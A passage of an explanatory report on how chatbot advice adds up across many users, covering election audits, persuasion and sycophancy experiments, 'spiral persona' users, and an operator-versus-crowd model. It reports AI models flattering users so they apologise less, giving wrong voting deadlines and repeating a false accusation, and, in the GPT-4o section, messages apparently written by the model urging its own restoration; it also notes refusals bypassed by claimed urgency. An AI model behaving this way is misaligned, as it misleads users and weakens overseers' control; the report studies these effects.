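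About a week after the election, CITP repeated the audit with 167 users and asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. CITP can't tell whether the date or the past tense caused the change.

Chatbots recommend candidates far more often in longer conversations. In the Yale experiment, when people asked for a recommendation without describing their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14 percent of conversations. Once people had explained their politics, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. When NPR, the American public radio network, tried something similar with five chatbots, all of them refused at first, but all except Gemini produced lists of candidates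 after a reporter claimed to be in a hurry. An audit that asks only one question can therefore miss most of the advice.

Recommendations based on each voter's own views don't necessarily push voters the same way, since two voters with opposite views should get opposite names. The design studio Convovo tested models that knew nothing about the voter, asking them through the developer interface to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI objected that the test demanded a choice and bypassed the consumer app, which declines to make one. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts get around the app's refusals and mostly lead to the same picks.

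Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them profiles of invented voters whose opinions matched particular parties. It compared the chatbots' advice with that of two established voting advice websites. In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, though the two parties together were polling at little more than a third of the seats. Centrist parties such as the CDA hardly ever came first, even for invented voters who agreed with them.

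A check for left-right bias could have missed this, because advice that sends left-leaning voters to one end of the political spectrum and right-leaning voters to the other can look balanced on average. In the election, both favoured parties lost seats and the CDA gained many. The chatbots may still have won the two parties some votes, but other influences clearly mattered more.

### Wrong deadlines and false stories

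An answer can be accurate but biased, for instance if it lists one candidate's achievements and the other's scandals. An answer can also be false without favouring anyone. An auditor can check a registration deadline against the law, but has no official reference for how much space each candidate deserves.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports an audit of seven AI products by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

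Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its test through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

Misleading chatbot answers about voting probably affected few people. In Pew's October survey, 40 percent of those who used chatbots for the election, or about 3 percent of all adults, looked for information on registering, polling places or postal voting. If each of them had asked one question and 5.9 percent had got a misleading answer, that would be about two adults in 1,000. Some of those would have noticed the mistake or voted anyway.

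Errors of this kind mostly lose votes for both sides, though not always equally. The start-up Forum AI found that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Such a mistake would hurt whichever party's supporters vote by post more, even though the answer doesn't mention a party.

IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so checking a second chatbot might often catch a wrong deadline. But rival products can share sources. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as all using or pointing to information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This is sensible because the information comes from election officials, but a mistake in it could reach users of all three companies' products.

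False stories are more likely to push everyone in one direction. In late October, a clip that was probably altered with AI accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, asked about it. AFP reported that the clip resembled Russian disinformation. If it was Russian disinformation, someone other than the AI systems' developers or users was trying to influence voters. Political campaigns also now write material for chatbots to find and repeat.

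### Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

Two experiments published in December 2025 show how much chatbots can move opinions when instructed to persuade. In one, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues instructed chatbots to argue for one of the two leading candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants came from online gig-work platforms and knew they were talking to an AI. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten. When asked how they would vote if the election were that day, about one participant in 25 in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries had switched to the chatbot's candidate.

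Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*) tested almost 77,000 British voters on more than 700 political topics. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that in one of the two studies, a brief conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

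The chatbots persuaded people mostly by being polite and offering evidence, and those told not to use facts were far less effective. Some of the evidence was false, particularly when the chatbots argued for right-leaning candidates. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, cautioned that people's voting intentions may differ from how they vote.

A later preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating money is still quite different from voting for a candidate.

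These experiments are a poor guide to what happens when a voter asks for neutral help. The researchers chose which side the chatbot would argue for, and the chatbot then picked facts to support it. A voter who asks for a comparison should get facts that favour both candidates, so their influence will largely cancel out. She has also chosen the question and can stop reading, whereas participants had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. The results do show what a company could attempt if it rewrote its chatbot's instructions to persuade voters, as xAI rewrote Grok's to change its politics.

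### Influence without an instruction to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to ordinary use. In this study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with one of three language models over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about 18 people switching from the Republican to the Democrat.

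The figures compare people's choices before and after the conversation, so some of the change may come from spending a few minutes thinking about the election. The models are also more than two years old, and developers have since worked on making political answers more even-handed. Still, the direction of the change is consistent with the Democratic picks that Convovo got from OpenAI's model.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a survey conducted around the 2024 UK general election and subsequent randomised experiments. Conversations with chatbots improved people's knowledge of political issues about as much as searching the internet did. This is reassuring about errors, but it doesn't rule out influence on votes, because a chatbot's choice of which true facts to present can still change a voter's mind.

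### What voting advice applications did

Germany has had a shared election adviser, the Wahl-O-Mat, since 2002. It is run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education and does not use a language model. It shows users 38 political statements, which the parties have also answered, and asks whether they agree, disagree or are neutral. A party gets two points when its answer matches the user's, one when the answers are a step apart, such as "agree" and "neutral", and none when they are opposites. Its score is its share of the points available.

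Suppose a user agrees with two statements and is neutral on a third, and a party answers "agree", "disagree" and "agree". The party gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points out of 6, a match of 50 percent. Users can also give double weight to the statements they care about most. People used the Wahl-O-Mat more than 20 million times before Germany's 2021 federal election, which had about 60 million eligible voters, although some people must have used it more than once.

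Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined the results of studies from several countries. People who used voting advice applications were more likely to report voting and changing their choice of party. The evidence was weaker in randomised experiments, which suggests that some of the difference comes from who uses these tools, since people who take the time to use them were probably going to vote anyway.

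The Wahl-O-Mat applies the same rule to everybody but matches a Green voter and a conservative voter with different parties. It could still skew everyone's results in the same way. If ten statements dealt with climate and only one with pensions, climate would outweigh pensions in everyone's result. Parties and journalists can notice this because the statements and the formula are public, but they can't inspect how ChatGPT weighs a voter's concern about rent against her views on immigration.

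Researchers have also built conversational voting advice tools. Semra Sevi and colleagues tested one in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party, and found large effects on knowledge, according to Macdonald (2026). *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes another experiment, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a nonpartisan chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. Higher turnout among a tool's users can change a result even if nobody changes sides, because it helps whichever candidate they already prefer.

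### Do the effects add up or cancel?

In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, called it "kind of a people pleaser". If a chatbot encourages Democrats to be more Democratic and Republicans to be more Republican, it could increase polarization without changing the vote count.

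CITP found a small effect of this kind. With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift for Republicans alone was not statistically significant. In the repeat audit, the overall shift was slightly smaller and could more easily have been chance.

On news questions that CITP asked in both audits, the slant that everyone received was roughly ten times as large as the personal pull, with an average score of about −0.9, on the Democratic side. The AI judges may have been biased themselves, and they might have scored an accurate account of bad news for a Republican administration as favouring Democrats. But if the shared slant affects readers at all, its effects won't cancel out, because it points the same way for everyone.

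When a chatbot simply agrees with each user, its effects on the two camps cancel only if the camps are about the same size. Suppose a million people consult a chatbot, 600,000 Democrats and 400,000 Republicans, and its encouragement stops one in 100 of each group from voting for the other side. The Democrats keep 6,000 votes and the Republicans 4,000, so the Democratic candidate's margin grows by 4,000 votes. With more than two parties, as in the Netherlands, strengthening support for parties at both ends of the political spectrum also takes votes from the centre.

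Opposite leans in rival chatbots could offset each other too, but again only if equal numbers of voters followed them. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, far more than used any rival. Even if the effects cancelled out overall, that wouldn't help people who had been misled or repair relations between groups that had grown more hostile.

### Elections that a small tilt could decide

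George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 8 percent of those voters, about 480,000 people, had consulted a chatbot, a net switch of 269 of them (about one in 1,800) from Bush to Al Gore would have reversed the result.

Few elections are that close. The table shows how far the margin between two candidates would move for different levels of use, if the switches all went one way after cancelling:

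| Share of voters who consult a chatbot | Net 1 in 100 of them switch | Net 1 in 25 of them switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 points | 0.24 points |
| 8% | 0.16 points | 0.64 points |
| 40% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

The last column is based on the American switching rate in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. That rate is probably too high for ordinary advice, because the chatbots in the experiment were trying to persuade. At the 8 percent that Pew found, even switching at that rate could change the result only in races with margins below about two thirds of a percentage point.

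The effect could be larger in contests where voters know little about the candidates. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots mainly for local races with little news coverage. Ballot measures have no party labels, and a single summary can frame the whole question. A journalist at Marketplace complained that Claude described a California campaign finance measure as giving candidates more funding choices, when he thought it was about big money in politics (Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*).

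Choices between similar candidates are also open to this kind of influence, because party loyalty doesn't settle them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. If thousands of liberals had asked the same question and followed the same advice, Bass would have gained votes from Raman, although each voter cared mainly about stopping Pratt. Bass and Raman both advanced.

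None of these studies connects the answers people received in ordinary use with the votes they cast. The town-by-town trial described earlier could supply that link, but running it in a real election would mean interfering with the vote. A safer study would survey the same voters before they consult a chatbot, soon afterwards and again after election day, and randomly offer some of them a different source of information. It would also have to track the models' answers, which can change during a campaign. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted during the 2024 campaign.

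## Evidence from personal decisions, writing and belief

Unlike votes and market prices, apologies, break-ups and messages that people rewrote with a chatbot's help don't appear in any public statistic. Researchers therefore have to look for possible collective effects, such as everyone becoming slightly slower to apologize, in experiments, collections of text and users' own accounts.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

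Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. This overstates the contrast with people, because choosing only those posts meant the forum's own rate had to be zero. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 48 percent more often than people did.

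Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an approving or a disapproving model. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

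The table shows how the approving replies changed the average ratings, compared with the disapproving ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
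| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and neither the tone nor the label detectably changed them. Telling people that the advice came from an AI therefore did not measurably protect them.

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is the closest of the three to ordinary use. The ratings also measure intentions, which people may not carry out. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In it, 75 percent of those who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got approving replies.

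These experiments don't measure uptake, because every participant received advice. In the live chat, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. If people without advice would have averaged 4.8, most of that difference came from approval lowering willingness, but if they would have averaged 4.5, most of it came from disapproval raising willingness.

In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral one. The flattering model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The researchers asked different questions from Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that disapproval may explain part of the gap in the earlier experiments. However, Cheng and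 colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, in which case a neutral model would be a poor stand-in for no advice.

### Opposite answers with the same effect

Suppose a couple argue because he came home late and she went to dinner without him. Each asks the same chatbot about the argument. It tells him that his work had to come first and tells her that she had waited long enough. The answers conflict, but both make an apology less likely.

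Flattery can therefore push a population in one direction even when each user gets a different answer. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel has a side in it, and the flattering answer is always that their side was right, so the effects can't cancel. They could cancel in the falling fund example, because an agreeable chatbot encouraged some savers to sell and others to hold.

The effect can also compound when both people in a quarrel ask the AI for advice. Suppose 100,000 couples quarrel, and each partner independently has a 50 percent chance of apologising. Neither partner apologises in 25,000 couples. If the AI's flattery lowers each partner's chance to 45 percent, that number rises by 21 percent, to 30,250.

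Switching to another chatbot gives people little protection against a slant they enjoy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated approving replies as better and were more inclined to come back for advice.

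Users may also struggle to find out which chatbot flatters least. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test that mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on the test that measures approval of the users themselves.

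Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments, in which 1,364 people either talked to an AI about personal matters every other day for three weeks or were in a group without one. By the end, people with the flattering model were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The outcome closest to behavior, self-reported time spent with other people, showed no detectable difference between the two groups.

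### Writing that becomes more alike

In an early experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike, so anyone who read the whole collection got less variety. Similarly, each of the two firms that shared a hiring algorithm had a good reason to use it, but they were jointly worse off when both did.

Some psychologists expect the same thing to happen to culture. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises a review article by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who concluded from earlier studies that chatbots mostly reflect the outlook of Western, well-off, educated, liberal men. On moral questions, for instance, their answers favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Co-author Morteza Dehghani describes a feedback loop in which people publish what chatbots write and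 developers train the next models on it.

This is an opinion piece without new data. The studies behind it suggest that the answers lean one way, but the effect on whole cultures is a prediction. Research on what users themselves write is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that ideas became less varied in messages to one model but more varied in messages to another, and when people wrote their own advice after talking to a model, their texts did not detectably converge.

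These studies of narrowing all measure text, which can change without any change in behaviour. For example, two strangers who have already decided to decline wedding invitations might each ask a chatbot to polish their reply, and their messages would sound alike. The quarrelling couple, in contrast, read quite different answers and then both did nothing. A researcher who measured only the similarity of the texts would find an effect in the strangers' case and miss the one in the couple's.

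### How a model's moral judgements could affect cooperation

People often help strangers partly because others notice and will think better of them. This works only if observers judge helpers and refusers in a suitable way, which can be hard, as when someone refuses to help a known cheat. If people began asking chatbots to judge such cases, the chatbots' moral rules could affect how much people cooperate.

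In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps another or refuses to. The person in need had either a good or a bad reputation, and the model had to call the potential helper good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed that it is good to help people with good reputations and bad to refuse them, but they disagreed about how to judge someone who helps or refuses a person with a bad reputation.

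To see what difference this makes, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly meet in pairs. One of the pair can pay a cost to give the other a benefit, typically five times as large. Some people always help, some never do and some help only those with a good name, and people tend to copy whoever is doing well. The table shows how often people helped under four rules when everyone shared the same view of everyone's reputation:

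| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Meetings in which people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does so badly because anyone who meets a cheat gets a bad reputation whatever she does, so bad reputations spread. Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

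The ranking changes when people form their own views of one another. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. Carl thinks well of Bob, so under stern judging he thinks badly of Ann and refuses to help her, and Ann's friends then think badly of Carl. In the simulation, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Cooperation held up better under rules close to image score, because they don't depend on who needed the help. A shared chatbot wouldn't necessarily prevent such disputes, because the same rule gives Ann and Carl opposite verdicts if they describe Bob differently.

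Pires and colleagues also gave some of the models the goal of maximising cooperation. All of those models moved towards image score, which produces less cooperation than simple standing when people share the same view of reputations. A model given a collective goal can therefore still choose a rule that works against it.

The simulation assumes that everyone consults one model and fully adopts its opinion, which is far more than any study of uptake supports. Its models are also old, and it leaves out how people may react to the use of AI itself. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people showed less trust and cooperation when an AI made decisions for the person they were dealing with. That experiment concerned delegation, and people may not react the same way to advice.

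### Users who posted on behalf of their chatbots

The closest known cases of users acting for a model come from Reddit. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with a name. Many of the chatbots' personas talked obsessively about spirals and recursion, so Lopez calls them spiral personas. The users posted manifestos that their chatbots had written, campaigned for AI rights and copied messages from one chatbot to another.

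Some users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Others saved descriptions of their persona so they could recreate it on another company's model. Many of the manifestos were openly intended for the training data of future models. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up by Lopez, about 30 percent of cases led to a project of this kind.

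These cases involve what people did, and the text they posted came straight from the model. But Lopez found them by searching Reddit by hand for people who fitted the pattern, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern was. Even 10,000 such users would have been only one in 19,000 of the 190 million people who Lopez assumes used ChatGPT each day. A chatbot might slightly influence each of the million savers, whereas here a tiny minority of users did a great deal.

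Studies of harmed users have the same weakness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Moore and colleagues, who found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Without similar logs from unharmed users, this finding doesn't show how often sycophancy leads to such harm.

The search method can also make the personas seem purposeful. Suppose chatbots produce 10,000 odd personas and ten of them happen to ask their users to post on Reddit. A researcher who searches Reddit will find mainly those ten, and they will all seem intent on spreading. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely emerged mostly without malicious intent, and compares it to biological parasites, which spread without intending to. *Persona Parasitology* replies that the comparison has so far been mainly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

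When moderators removed the posts, users often set up their own forums, which does look like the persistence that Dennett's test requires. But people who believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble would do that anyway, as a commenter on Lopez's post more or less argued. The chatbot may have encouraged the belief, and the users then acted on it for their own reasons.

### Did the users copy one another?

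Spiral personas could have spread because users imitated one another. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from somewhere else. People who read the same forums would also pick up the same vocabulary and ask their chatbots about it.

Lopez nevertheless thinks the main themes usually arose independently. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published what they took to be their own insights, which suggests these users hadn't knowingly copied anyone. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and Lopez reports that it would talk about spirals even without a seed. Anthropic had also seen copies of Claude drift into similar mystical language when talking to each other.

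The timing is less helpful. Cases multiplied in early April 2025, so Lopez suspects a late March update more than the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew a month later, but a viral post could also explain a sudden rise. The model probably supplied the themes and users then spread them, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. An experiment could give GPT-4o and another model to people who had never seen the forums, and count how often spirals came up with each.

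### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Users protested, some of them grieving as if for a friend, and OpenAI restored the model within days. According to CivAI, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the messages asking him to bring it back were clearly written by GPT-4o itself.

If so, the model's words reached someone at the company that controlled it because users chose to send them. But a user who wanted GPT-4o back might simply have asked it to draft the message, so knowing that it wrote the text doesn't settle who had the idea. The users had also all lost the same product on the same day, which is enough to start a campaign without any prompting from a chatbot. To show that GPT-4o prompted the messages, a researcher would need the earlier conversations and would have to check whether it raised the subject first.

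About half of the accounts Lopez was following stopped posting about spirals after GPT-4o's retirement. This might suggest that the posting depended on the model, but GPT-4o soon returned, and some users would have lost interest anyway.

### Effects too small for these experiments

Very few studies measure how personal advice affects what a population does. The UK trial of advice-following relied on self-reports. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions and a letter, and Pires and colleagues only ran a simulation.

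Sample size is part of the problem. Suppose half of all people apologise after a quarrel, and a chatbot lowers that to 49 percent. If a million users each had one quarrel, 10,000 fewer would apologise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups. With 400 in each, roughly the size of the live-chat experiment, the change would have to be about ten percentage points for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

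A chatbot provider could recruit enough people, and might randomly vary whether answers about quarrels mention the other person's point of view, then ask users a month later whether they had made up. But one partner's apology often prompts the other's, and both may use the same chatbot, so the provider would do better to randomly assign each household to one kind of answer and ask both partners what happened.

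## Whether many users differ in kind from one operator

Small effects on many users can add up, whereas with one operator the outcome depends entirely on what that person does. The two cases are easiest to compare when the advice and the amount of money are the same.

### One treasurer or a million savers

Suppose a company treasurer has $1 billion in cash, and an AI model advises her to move all of it into government bonds. She follows such advice with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the money where it is. On average she moves $750 million, but each time she moves either $1 billion or nothing.

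Now suppose a million savers with $1,000 each get the same advice and follow it with the same probability. They also move $750 million on average. If they decide independently, though, the standard deviation is only about $0.43 million, compared with $433 million for the treasurer. The change is gradual, as the table shows for different numbers of people who share the $1 billion equally:

| People deciding | Each controls | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that less than half the money moves |
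|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $433 million | 25% |
| 10 | $100 million | $137 million | 2% |
| 100 | $10 million | $43 million | Under 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0.43 million | Practically zero |

The extra reliability comes from the number of independent decisions, not from the number of people. If the treasurer made 1,000 separate decisions about $1 million each, the standard deviation would fall to about $14 million. In practice her decisions probably wouldn't be independent, since someone who distrusts the model one day is likely to distrust it the next.

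The probability of 0.75 is close to the share of people who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed a chatbot's advice, but reported following is not the same as uptake. Real people also often follow advice only part of the way. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance between eleven products. An AI model then recommended either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio to each participant, who could revise the original choice. About 81 percent did so, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested change.

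Overall, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 80 percent of the money into shares and the other 40 percent, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points. Choi and colleagues assigned the recommendations at random, so the advice caused this difference, though the savings were hypothetical and the performance bonus was small.

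A treasurer who complies only partly is more like the savers. One who always moved half of what the model suggested would move $500 million every time, and so would be even more predictable than the savers.

### When everyone refuses at once

The crowd's reliability depends on the savers deciding independently. Suppose that in one month out of ten, a news story about the AI company makes them all refuse the advice, and that in other months each follows it with probability 0.75, as before. The average falls to $675 million, and the standard deviation rises to $225 million, about 500 times what it was. If a shared event always decided whether all the savers followed or all refused, the crowd would be as unreliable as the treasurer.

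A much weaker influence is enough to do damage. If such stories appear in half of all months and lower the share who follow the advice from 80 to 70 percent, the total is about $800 million in some months and $700 million in others. The standard deviation is $50 million and, as with the correlated traders, adding more people doesn't reduce it.

On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, according to a Sensor Tower estimate cited in Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges*. Installs of Claude rose by 51 percent on the same day. These percentages don't show what share of users left ChatGPT, and those who switched may have got much the same advice from Claude.

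### Six differences

Reliability is only one way in which the treasurer and the savers differ. The table compares them on six others:

| Question | Treasurer | Savers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets a goal for the $1 billion? | She or her company | Nobody | Kind |
| What does one refusal stop? | Everything | $1,000 | Degree |
| Does the adviser learn the result? | If she reports it | Some individual results and public prices | Degree |
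| Can the adviser order steps in time? | Yes | For each saver, but not according to what the others have done | Kind |
| Does anyone see the whole? | She does | Usually nobody | Degree |
| Who is responsible for the total? | She and her company | Often nobody | Kind |

If the treasurer's goal is to have $600 million in bonds, she stops buying when she reaches that amount. A saver has no reason to stop when the savers' total reaches $600 million, since she only wants a good return on her own $1,000. Adding more savers does not create a goal for the total, so the difference is one of kind. The developer or an attacker could have such a goal, but it would not be the savers' goal.

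A single refusal matters less as more people share the money, so in this respect many users differ from one operator in degree. The difference also depends on how an organisation makes decisions. If a transfer needs the signatures of three officers who each agree independently with probability 0.75, it goes through 42 percent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent can therefore make an organisation less reliable than one person, whereas a crowd whose members act separately is more reliable.

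The adviser usually learns more from the treasurer than from the savers, but the treasurer might not report back either. Nobody needs to see the savers' total at present, but a company or regulator could add up their transfers every year, every day or every minute. Both differences can shrink gradually.

Suppose a plan has five steps, and people follow each with probability 0.75. The treasurer completes the plan 24 percent of the time. About 237,000 of the million savers complete it with their own money, so the crowd reliably carries out about a quarter of the plan. But the crowd has trouble when some savers must wait for others. If the second half of the money should move only after the first half has arrived, the treasurer can check her account and wait. A saver in the second half can't tell when the others have finished, and neither can an adviser whose conversations share no information,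 however large the crowd is.

If the bonds lose value, the company can ask the treasurer why she moved $1 billion into them. Each saver can explain only what she did with her own $1,000. This is a difference in kind, and it arises because nobody set a target for the savers' total. If somebody had, that person could be responsible for the result.

### The argument that the difference is only one of degree

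Whether a model advises one operator or many users, its policy turns questions into answers and people turn the answers into transfers. Large organisations seem to fall between these two cases. For example, an investment company might have 10,000 employees who each manage $100,000 and consult the same AI model. Head office sets a target for the total and checks it every evening, but the employees have their own reasons for working there, know little about the company as a whole and sometimes ignore instructions.

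Now suppose head office checks the total once a week, then once a month, and then stops setting a target. Finally, suppose it lets the employees keep the money as their own. They have become savers, and it is hard to say which change turned one kind of system into another.

But two cases can differ in kind even if a gradual path connects them. If a thermostat's sensor works less and less often, the thermostat eventually becomes a timer, which can't keep a room at 20 degrees when the weather changes. The comparison between the company and the savers should therefore depend on whether the company can do something that the savers can't, however large their group.

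### The argument that the difference is one of kind

On this view, a crowd can produce a broad shift but can't carry out a plan that must react to events, because it has no common goal or shared memory. Suppose somebody wants $600 million of savers' $1 billion to move into bonds. If savers follow the advice three quarters of the time, a model that recommends bonds in 80 percent of its answers will move that amount on average, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The standard deviation is only $0.49 million. This works even if no saver knows about the target and the model keeps no memory of its conversations.

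The next month, the savers have new money to invest, but a news story lowers the share who follow the advice to 60 percent, so only $480 million moves instead of $600 million. A treasurer who noticed the $120 million shortfall would send the rest. No saver knows about the shortfall, and the model keeps recommending bonds in 80 percent of its answers. Having more savers would not reduce the shortfall, because with ten million savers who had $100 each, the total would be even closer to $480 million.

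This argument shows a difference in kind, but it is narrower than it might seem. A crowd can react to public events if the adviser's policy includes a suitable rule, such as recommending bonds only while they pay more than 4 percent. The model could use web search to check the current rate. But the model couldn't look up the savers' total, which isn't public, or reliably infer it from a change in bond prices, which could have many other causes.

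Separate conversations might also coordinate without shared memory. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 20 models in games where players who can't communicate try to make the same choice. In the classic example, two people win a prize only if they pick the same number from 1 to 100, and they often choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family did better still. The models did worse than people when the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge, and longer reasoning did not help.

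One model could therefore choose the first of the month as the day to move money in each of a million conversations. But the games that Aharon and colleagues used call for choices that stand out from the start. The results don't show that a model running in separate conversations could detect a $120 million shortfall and coordinate a way to make it up.

### An adviser that remembers each user

Memory makes the saver's conversations more like an operator loop, because the chatbot can learn the result of its advice and put her next steps in order. On Monday it suggests a bond fund. On Friday she reports that her broker wants a $15 fee, and the chatbot, which remembers her plan, suggests a cheaper fund.

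It might also have more influence on what she does. If memory raised the share of savers who follow the advice by four percentage points, roughly the effect of personal details in the UK trial, savers would move another $40 million.

But a million of these loops don't form one loop for the $1 billion. If a news story leads every saver to refuse the advice, each conversation still contains only one refusal. The chatbot can respond to that saver's worries, but it has no information about the total and no target to compare it with. Memory of each user therefore closes the gap in feedback and timing for individual savers, but not for the crowd.

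### An adviser that sees live totals

Suppose the chatbot now receives data on how much money the savers have moved, and somebody has given it a target of $600 million. After a month in which only $480 million moves, it recommends bonds in every answer instead of in 80 percent of them. If 60 percent of savers still follow the advice, the total returns to $600 million.

The main feature of the operator loop is the ability to correct the overall result. The mass case gains this ability only when the chatbot has both a target for the total and information about the total. Without a target, it would have no reason to change its answers, and without information about the total, it would have no basis for deciding when to change them.

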